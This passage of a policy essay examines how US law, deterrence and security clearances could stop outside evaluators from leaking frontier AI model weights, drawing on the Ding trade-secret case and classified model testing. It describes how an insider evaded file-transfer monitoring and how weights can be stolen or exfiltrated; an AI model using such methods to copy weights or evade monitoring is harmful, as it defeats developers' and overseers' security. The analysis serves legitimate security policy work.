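The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer system off limits under the CFAA, or whether only code can. The Justice Department took the narrower view in its 2022 charging policy, saying it would bring such cases only where code or configuration separates the forbidden area from the rest of the system. It also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which offers some reassurance to evaluators who attack safeguards. A later administration could change both rules without Congress. Still, a developer that wants the CFAA to protect its weights should restrict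 access on the server as well as in the NDA.

*Van Buren* matters less if an evaluator sabotages a model. The offence of intentional damage does not depend on "exceeds authorized access", the phrase the Court narrowed, and permission to fine-tune a model would hardly cover planting a backdoor in it.

The Congressional Research Service (2014) observed that prosecutors could often charge a trade secret thief under the CFAA as well. Since 2021 they have been much less able to do so when the thief is an insider, and most evaluators with deeper access are insiders for this purpose.

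### Civil claims and confidential reports to government

A developer can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, whether or not it has a contract with the person who leaked. It can seek an injunction, compensation for its loss and for the defendant's gain, and additional damages of up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of a laptop or drive without warning the owner. The developer does not have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit anyone, so the Act covers someone who publishes weights on principle. As with contract damages, the main weakness is that few individuals could pay.

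The 2016 Act also created an immunity, now in section 1833. An individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The individual may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Contracts with employees, contractors and consultants must mention the immunity. An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from the person who should have received it.

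This protection is valuable but has four limits for evaluators. It covers reports of suspected violations of law, not of lawful dangers. It protects an "individual", so a nonprofit that sends the report in its own name cannot be sure it is covered. It applies only to liability under trade secret law, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. It also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

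### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains large AI models. Like an evaluator with deeper access, he had permission to see much of what he took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, and less than a month later received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. It also says that by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers.

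The files described Google's custom AI chips, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These are tools for training models, and the indictment does not accuse him of taking any model's weights. The government says he transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

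Google had stronger defences than most companies. It logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and raised an alert if someone badged into an office in one country while logging in from another. Ding got round the monitoring by pasting text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door to make it seem he was at work.

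On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files from China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

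Ding had also signed a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct when he joined, and completed security training. None of this stopped him, which is a reason not to expect much from an oath alone.

Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret. They did not bring a CFAA charge. One might expect this after *Van Buren*, since he had used his own login to read files his job allowed him to read. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

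Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August and acquitted him of those charges. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But the prosecution still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he stole the files, and its best evidence of a plan to work with Chinese state bodies dated from late 2023, months after the charged uploads. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years.

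On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts restitution at nearly $190,000 and the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Either fine is small compared with the value of the technology. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss and citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. Ding is appealing his conviction.

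Other sentences for trade secret crimes vary widely. The Department of Justice reported that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile detection technology, received 46 months for a single count. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that the defendant was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor designs. In the *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors sought 27 months for Anthony Levandowski, who had taken files from Google's self-driving car project, and cited the need to deter others. He received 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of that time.

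A thief who published a frontier model's weights would probably get a harsher sentence than Ding, because federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the size of the loss. But an evaluator who looked up these cases would not conclude that a ten-year sentence was likely.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. OpenAI staff had found the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, plugged into the back of a television on about 30 September. The company concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors say that cameras had recorded the engineer near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that on 5 October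 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. They also say that security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag that held his wallet.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials describe an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

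He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not with taking model weights. That offence carries up to five years in prison, and the prosecutor need not prove that anyone in the room said anything valuable or that the defendant meant to profit. An evaluator embedded at a company could do similar damage lawfully, at least at first. If staff invite her to a meeting and she remembers what they say, she has intercepted nothing. If she repeats it to her next employer, the prosecutor would have to prove every element of trade secret theft.

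### What the existing laws miss

The clearest gap in these laws is that they don't cover carelessness. Trade secret theft requires knowledge and intent, and the CFAA offence of obtaining information requires intentional access. An evaluator who posts an access key online by mistake commits neither crime, even if a stranger then uses the key to take the weights.

The law may also fail to cover disclosure for reasons of conscience, though this gap is less certain. An evaluator who publishes a model's weights because she thinks everyone should have them wants no money, and may not want anyone else to make any. A prosecutor would argue that she must have intended an economic benefit to the people and companies who would use the model for free. A jury might well agree, but the defence could cite her motive as evidence against that intent. The prosecutor's case would be much weaker if she had published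 only evidence that the model was dangerous, since it is hard to see whom she would have meant to benefit economically.

An evaluator's findings may not be trade secrets. A trade secret must have value because others who could profit from it do not know it. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards might qualify, and so might details of a failed training method that would save a rival months of work. The bare conclusion that a model helps with bioweapons mostly embarrasses its developer, and trade secret law does not protect information just because it is embarrassing.

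*Van Buren* left another gap for the misuse of legitimate access. An evaluator who queries an unrestricted model for private purposes may break no federal law until she does something harmful with the answers.

The Economic Espionage Act applies to conduct overseas if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if someone commits part of the offence in the United States, but it is often hard to enforce against thieves abroad. Prosecutors need the defendant in custody, and many countries will not extradite their own citizens. The United States has begun to use financial sanctions instead. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker and two companies, its first use of a 2023 law on trade secret theft, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October it sanctioned Zhisuan and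 four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Beijing investor that had backed Zhisuan, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions may make investors more wary of stolen technology, but they will do little to deter an intelligence service.

A sworn-status offence could close some of these gaps. Its greatest advantage would be that prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant held the status, that the information was protected, and that she knowingly disclosed it without permission. They would not have to prove her motive. That could matter more than a longer maximum sentence, since the espionage case against Ding failed over intent even though the jury was sure he took the files. The offence could also cover using a model for anything other than the evaluation, which would restore, for sworn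 evaluators, the liability for misusing authorised access that *Van Buren* removed from the CFAA.

Legislators could extend criminal liability for leaking weights to gross negligence, as US law already does for national defence information. But a threat of prison for honest mistakes could discourage evaluators from reporting a lost key in the first hour, when the developer can still cancel it. A better rule would make prompt reporting a defence.

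US trade secret and computer crime law leaves a gap around evaluators' findings. An offence for sworn evaluators should mostly leave that gap open so that they can still publish warnings, but it should cover hazardous details such as an unfixed jailbreak. The offence would do almost nothing about thieves abroad, because they would never have taken the oath.

### The expected sanction

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form:

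expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of conviction once detected × penalty

A person who calculates in this way breaks the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected sanction. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that a sworn-status offence exists and covers gross negligence.

| Person | Chance of detection | Chance of conviction | Penalty | Expected sanction |
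|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator bribed to copy weights | 40% | 70% | 5 years | 1.4 years |
| Careless evaluator, once a leak has happened | 90% | 30% | 1 year | About 3 months |
| Agent of a foreign state | 50% | 5% | 15 years | About 4.5 months |

Suppose an evaluator is offered a $1 million bribe and would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison. If she faces a five-year sentence, a 40 per cent chance of detection and a 70 per cent chance of conviction if detected, her expected sanction is worth $700,000, which is less than the bribe. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of detection raises the expected sanction to $1.4 million. If she expects a sentence like Ding's, with the original chances of detection and conviction, it falls to about $140,000. No sentence can deter every bribe. Even if detection and conviction were certain, a $10 million bribe would outweigh ten years in prison,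 which she would pay $5 million to avoid.

A careless evaluator does not expect to cause a leak at all. Suppose sloppy habits give her a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a year, and good habits a 0.5 per cent chance. Her expected prison time is then about two days a year if she is sloppy and half a day if she is careful. Few people would follow tedious security procedures every week to avoid a day and a half in prison. But if an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing her sloppy habits, and noticing them leads to a six-month suspension 80 per cent of the time, her expected sanction is 2.4 months without work, even if nothing leaks.

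The agent's expected prison time is low mostly because he is unlikely to be convicted, since he can return to his home country or may never have left it. Doubling his sentence to 30 years would add only four and a half months. Even that increase may overstate how much the longer sentence would deter the theft, because the punishment falls on the agent, and the state he works for can use someone else.

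### Certainty and severity

People seem to respond much more to the chance of detection than to the length of the sentence, although in theory doubling either should have the same effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found far more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He added that almost all the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of being caught rather than what happens in court afterwards.

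David Lee and Justin McCrary found that when young offenders in Florida turn 18 and face adult sentences, their odds of offending fall by only about 2 per cent. A very large increase in punishment can have more effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, cut felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among people who already had two strikes.

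Most of this research concerns street crime. Evaluators are mostly educated, have valuable careers, and have time to think before they act, so they may respond more to penalties of every kind than the people studied. But any prison sentence might end an evaluator's career, in which case the difference between five years and ten would matter even less. A more relevant review, of corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) found the clearest effects where regulators combined several measures, and weaker evidence for punishment alone.

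If this research carries over to evaluators, money spent on detection would deter more leaks than a higher maximum sentence. A developer could give each evaluator a slightly different copy of a model, so that a leaked file would identify its source. It could also log every large transfer, have someone read the logs within hours, and tell evaluators that it does so. Google's logs contained the evidence against Ding for more than a year before anyone looked for it, so he had reason to think his method worked.

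### Prison, fines and other penalties

Prison is the only penalty that a bribed evaluator cannot cover with the bribe or with insurance. It suits deliberate theft but is a poor fit for carelessness. It is also slow and uncertain. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

Fines on individuals add little deterrence to a prison sentence, since the largest ones exceed what most people own. They may be more useful for minor breaches, such as taking notes home, where prison would be excessive. An agency could also impose them without a criminal trial.

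Loss of accreditation seems a mild penalty, but it could deter more than expected. An appointing body can act within weeks and on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. In the example of the evaluator offered a $1 million bribe, we can assume that losing her status would cost her $150,000 a year for ten years. If she has a 40 per cent chance of being detected and, once detected, a 90 per cent chance of being struck off, this adds $540,000 to her expected sanction. That brings the total to $1.24 million, which is more than the bribe. However, the threat of losing accreditation deters only people who want to stay in the field. Ding was planning to leave Google and run his own company, so losing his good standing there would have mattered little to him.

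Making the employing institution liable penalises the people who can prevent leaks. A nonprofit's managers decide who gets access, whether anyone checks the logs and how quickly to revoke staff logins. Existing law puts little pressure on them. An organisation convicted of trade secret theft can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, but it is usually guilty only if the employee acted at least partly for its benefit. An employee who sells weights for personal gain doesn't meet that test. A regulatory penalty based on how poor the controls were would fit better. If the penalty were based on the value of the lost model, one leak would bankrupt any small evaluator, and fear of this might leave the work to large consultancies.

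Under a bonding scheme, the evaluator or its employer deposits money or buys a guarantee, and forfeits it after a serious breach. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a version for law enforcers in 1974, in which officials would post a bond, collect the interest while they served, and get the money back if they retired honestly. Because the money is set aside in advance, a bond solves part of the problem of defendants who cannot pay. On the same assumptions as before, a $500,000 bond would add $180,000 to the bribed evaluator's expected sanction. Few researchers could deposit that much, so in practice the employer or a funder would have to provide it, and the individual would feel the loss less. Part of the evaluator's pay could instead go into a fund that she receives some years after the work ends. A court or public body should decide on any forfeiture, since a developer with that power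 could use it against an evaluator whose report it disliked.

The most promising way to deter a bribed evaluator is therefore to combine reliable detection, a credible prison sentence of moderate length and the loss of a career. Careless evaluators need inspections and small, frequent penalties, with liability for employers that tolerate bad habits. No penalty on this list is likely to stop a state agent. The useful measures against state agents are preventive, such as vetting evaluators and keeping the weights where no evaluator can copy them.

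### Why punishment cannot recall copied weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies that are just as good. Recovering one copy may therefore not undo the theft, as returning a stolen painting would. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A criminal case takes years, and even an emergency court order issued the same day may come too late.

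Court remedies depend on finding the copies or the people who hold them. A judge can order forfeiture and destruction after a conviction for trade secret theft, but officers can only destroy files they have located. Injunctions only work on people whom the court can identify and punish for contempt, which excludes most anonymous downloaders and anyone in a country that ignores the order. The developer cannot disable stolen weights as it could a stolen password, because they run on the holder's own machines without contacting the developer. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but they may remain useful for an attack much longer, since a model that can help design a pathogen can do so just as well after its successor comes out.

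Criminal law can still limit the damage if the thief has not yet shared the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* judged that Google's material was gone whichever statute applied. That may be too pessimistic. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If so, the FBI may have recovered most of the copies when it seized his devices and searched his cloud accounts in January 2024. He had kept the files to himself for up to 19 months, but if a thief posted a model on a file-sharing network, the police would have less than a day to recover it before it spread.

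## Security clearances as a model for access to weights

Punishment cannot recover copied weights, so it makes sense to check people before giving them access. Governments have long done this for their own secrets. A security clearance is a government's finding, after an investigation, that someone may receive classified information. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), from a recruitment site, reports that 3.7 million people held US clearances at the end of fiscal year 2023, about 1.26 million of them at the Top Secret level. A few hundred AI evaluators would hardly add to that number. The harder problem is that the system exists to protect the government's secrets, and a company's weights are not normally among them.

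### How a clearance works

A researcher cannot apply for a clearance on her own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her, according to USFCR's guide for government contractors, *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026). Executive Order 13526, reproduced in the White House's *21st Century Government*, requires agencies to establish her need for access before they start the paperwork. If she works for a nonprofit, it also needs a facility clearance, and officials will ask whether foreigners own or influence it.

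She then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background checks, compares her answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, its investigators also interview people who know her.

Officials called adjudicators weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. They look at large debts, which make a bribe more tempting, and at relatives abroad, whom a foreign government could threaten. A past problem does not always disqualify an applicant, because adjudicators consider the whole record. A statute in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) calls for government employees to get reasons, and a chance to respond, when an agency refuses or withdraws access. But the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988)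 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts seldom review the merits of a refusal.

Someone with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" before she can see a file at her clearance level. The order defines "need to know" as a finding within the executive branch that she requires specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An evaluator who tests models for the public's benefit rather than for an agency might never meet that definition, even if the government had vetted her thoroughly.

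The standard agreement binds a clearance holder for life unless the government releases her from it. If she is unsure whether information is classified, she must check with an official before disclosing it, and she gives up any money she earns from an unauthorised disclosure. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as she holds the clearance. This "continuous vetting" has replaced a fresh investigation every five years or so. ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, reports that continuous vetting covers about 984,000 contractor staff. Their employers complain that an unresolved alert can keep someone off a new project, with no deadline for resolving it. Some clearance holders must also submit their writing to the government for prepublication review.

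### Waiting times and penalties

ClearanceJobs reported these averages for contractors in 2026, in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The government's targets are 40 days for Secret and 75 for Top Secret. Its own progress report, the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), gives 44 and 57 days, but these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. None of the reported times can be trusted to the day. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

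If a sponsor applied for an evaluator's Top Secret clearance on 1 January and the case took the average time, the evaluator would be ready to start at the end of August. By then, a model that was nearly finished in January would probably have been on sale for months.

Under the Espionage Act, someone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence and, in a few circumstances, death. Taking classified documents home without permission carries up to five years. Agencies can also punish negligence without going to court, through a reprimand, a suspension or loss of access.

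### Why the government can classify findings but not weights

Executive Order 13526 still set the rules for classifying information in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the head of ISOO, the federal office that oversees those rules. Under the order, an official with classification authority may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and its disclosure must be likely to damage national security in a way the official can describe.

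A frontier model's weights might well meet the damage test, and they could fall under the category of scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The obstacle is the requirement of government ownership or control. A company trains a model with its own money on computers it owns or rents, so the government ordinarily has no claim to the weights.

An agency could avoid this problem by paying a company to train a model for it. If a developer lent an agency a copy of its own model, the agency might be able to classify that copy, but the developer could still show its identical copy to anyone. Prosecutors might instead use the Espionage Act, which protects "national defence information" whether or not anyone has classified it. But courts have generally asked whether the government kept such information closely held, so the developer's control of the weights would again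 be an obstacle.

Findings are much easier to classify than weights, because the government produces the results when its own staff test a model. Current law is therefore nearly the opposite of what outside evaluation needs. The findings can be classified even though the public has good reason to see them, while the weights, which nobody should leak, fall outside the classification system.

The White House order bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, restrain competition or spare an organisation embarrassment. A failed safety test therefore cannot be classified merely because it makes the developer look bad. But if the test also reveals how to defeat a safeguard, an official can easily describe the damage that disclosure could do.

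### Restricted Data and what Congress would have to write

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not mention ownership. An official does not have to classify the information, because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a principle lawyers call "born secret".

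The government has applied the born-secret rule to private companies and citizens. In the early 1970s it controlled the laser-fusion research of a private company, KMS Fusion. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is compatible with the First Amendment. A similar law for AI would raise the same question.

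The Act's penalties depend heavily on intent. Someone who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can receive life in prison. Someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect can receive ten years. A contractor who knowingly discloses the data to an unauthorised person without such intent or belief faces a fine of at most $12,500.

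To create an equivalent for weights, Congress would first have to define which weights the law covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to apply, but as chips improve it will cover more and more ordinary models. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities targets the risk more directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether its weights are secret. Congress would also have to decide whether the definition includes fine-tuned versions of a covered model and imitations trained on its answers.

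Congress would then have to decide who may hold the weights. If it followed the Atomic Energy Act, the developer's own engineers would need clearances before any outside evaluator did, and many foreign engineers would have to stop work. The law would also have to allow for normal business, since a commercial model, unlike a bomb design, runs on thousands of servers, some of them abroad, and answers questions from the public all day. If the restrictions destroyed much of the model's value, the developer could demand compensation, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution's protection of property extends to trade secrets.

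Most of this is unnecessary if the aim is only to let evaluators see weights. Congress could impose a duty of secrecy on anyone who receives weights as an appointed evaluator, without restricting the developer's own copies. The duty would come from the evaluator's status, much as it does for researchers at the Census Bureau, and the government would not have to classify a commercial product.

### What a signed agreement can restrict

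Frank Snepp was a CIA officer in Saigon when it fell in 1975. When he joined the agency, he had promised not to publish anything about it without its approval, during or after his employment. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book highly critical of the American evacuation, without submitting it for review. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

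In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that former CIA officer Frank Snepp had breached a position of trust by publishing a book without submitting it for review. He had to hand his earnings from the book to the government, and an injunction required him to submit future writing for review. The majority thought the CIA, rather than the former officer, should judge what was safe to print, because an author may not see how a seemingly harmless detail fits with others. The dissenters objected that the Court had imposed a drastic remedy that neither Congress nor the contract had authorised.

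An evaluator who signed a similar agreement could break it with a report that contained no secrets. If the agreement required her to submit everything relating to the tests for review, publishing "The developer ignored our warning" without submitting it might be as much of a breach as publishing a page of source code. Taking her profits would have little effect, because evaluators usually give their reports away. The injunction is the greater threat, since a judge can jail someone who defies it.

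The *Snepp* ruling probably would not apply to an ordinary contract between an evaluator and a developer, because it relied on the special trust between an intelligence agency and its officer and on the government's interest in national security. But if the government became a party to evaluators' secrecy agreements, it could use the ruling to defend very broad terms. A statute for evaluators should therefore list what they must submit for review, give the reviewer a short deadline, and let evaluators publish if the reviewer misses it.

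### Testing for nuclear risk in a top-secret environment

Cleared government staff already test commercial models. In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, began adversarial testing of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The company prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and the pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

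The government had to do this work itself, because a private tester cannot reliably tell whether an answer about bomb design is correct without knowing secret information. But the secrecy mainly protected the government's own nuclear information. In the tests Anthropic has described, people put prompts to a model, which is black-box access and did not require the weights. The project is good evidence that cleared experts can test a model, but it provides little evidence about whether a clearance would persuade a developer to offer deeper access.

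Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but a year of testing did lead to work it could publish. The NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons with no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

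From those three figures, an outsider can calculate that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were about weapons, if every error was a missed weapons prompt. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80. On real traffic the classifier did raise false alarms, including some for conversations about events in the Middle East, which a further step cleared by summarising flagged conversations together.

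Readers can check some of the reasoning behind the safeguard, but they don't know how much nuclear help Claude gave before Anthropic built it. That may be the right limit on disclosure. The arrangement worked because the agency planned from the start for a product that people without clearances could use.

A more recent exercise had a worse outcome for the public. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An official then told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours during tests with intelligence agencies, but had not necessarily exploited them that quickly (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The difference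 matters, but no public report settled which account was right.

Classified testing is also becoming more formal. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, creates a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may voluntarily give the government any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. IAPS, an AI policy institute, points out that the order does not settle how much about the threshold will become public.

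### Vetting and secure rooms

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model. It defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who put in limited effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the leading cyber powers, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. Background checks are most useful against the methods that involve people, such as bribing or blackmailing staff or getting a spy hired.

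Besides vetting, Nevo and colleagues recommend programmes to detect insider threats, fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access to them, and interfaces that make them hard to extract. Hurel and colleagues propose a similar mixture for outside evaluators. Developers and evaluators would screen personnel together, and each person's access could depend on their clearance or on the scope of the test. The weights would stay in environments that block exports, or in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that can run a model without revealing it.

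When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it began limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that the size of the weights would make them slow to steal. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to copy, and an evaluator who only reads text needs far less bandwidth than that. Anthropic did not claim that these protections would stop a sophisticated insider. If a developer cannot be sure of stopping its own staff, it has reason to worry about evaluators with similar access. But clearing only the evaluators would leave the staff, who are the larger group, unvetted, and a foreign intelligence service could approach one of them instead.

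Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 evaluators would steal the weights if she could, that vetting keeps out half of such people, and that a secure room defeats 95 per cent of attempts. Among 100 evaluators we would expect one theft with neither measure, 0.5 with vetting alone, 0.05 with the room alone and 0.025 with both. In this example, the room prevents more thefts than vetting does. Vetting would be more important for protecting training methods, because an evaluator could memorise them and leave with nothing for a guard to find.

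Developers seem willing to place weights on government premises that have both cleared staff and secure facilities. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Because these scientists were customers, OpenAI had more to gain than it would from an audit. The agreement is still the nearest thing to a precedent for entrusting weights to cleared outsiders, though the guarded building and isolated machines may have mattered at least as much as the clearances.

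### The costs of requiring a clearance

The best argument for clearances is that they can prevent leaks, whereas trade secret law can only respond to them. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, is a Chinese national and would not have qualified for a clearance. Even if he had, he would have been required to report foreign travel and outside work, so his trips to China and his start-up might have been discovered sooner.

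Clearances do not prevent every leak. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a Top Secret clearance, began posting hundreds of pages of intelligence on a chat server in 2022 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Some of his colleagues had noticed him looking at material he had no reason to read but did not report all they knew. His case supports the earlier point about detection, since the investigation that cleared him mattered less than whether anyone acted on his later behavior. It is hard to say how well the system works overall, because nobody can count the leaks it prevented.

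With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, a rule that would have excluded Ding and would exclude much of the field. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but many have not. The government has already restricted access by nationality once, in the June 2026 directive requiring Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Allied governments could clear their own citizens for joint tests, but this would not help a foreign researcher at an American nonprofit.

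Others would rule themselves out. A researcher may not want to give the government a list of her foreign friends, or accept lifelong limits on what she can publish, for a few weeks' work. To enlarge the pool, the Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's standards for frontier models. These centres already have suitable staff and secure buildings, and their operating agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The proposal is sensible for cyber capabilities, but the centres do depend on government money and probably have less experience than METR or Apollo Research in testing whether a model deceives its users.

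Delay is easier to fix. An agency could clear a pool of evaluators before any particular model was ready, and it could grant interim clearances once early checks came back clean. Either step would require the agency to drop the rule that evaluators must have a specific need before they are cleared, or to count membership of the pool as the need.

A clearance also gives the government of the day power over who may evaluate models. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An evaluator who depended on a clearance could lose her livelihood over a colleague's opinions. Developers can fall out with the government too. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let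 the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Energy Department then began to review all its contracts with the company, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The dispute thus put the nuclear safety work in doubt.

Secrecy about findings is a more lasting problem, which the White House order partly addresses. Where only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put that part in a classified annex whenever practicable, so that the rest can be public. A cleared person may challenge a classification without fear of retribution and appeal to a panel of senior officials, whose procedures ISOO reformed in August 2026. But the challenge procedure excludes documents that evaluators submit for prepublication review, so it offers little help to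 the people most likely to publish a warning. Declassified findings might still not be released, because the White House has also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

### Vetting without classification

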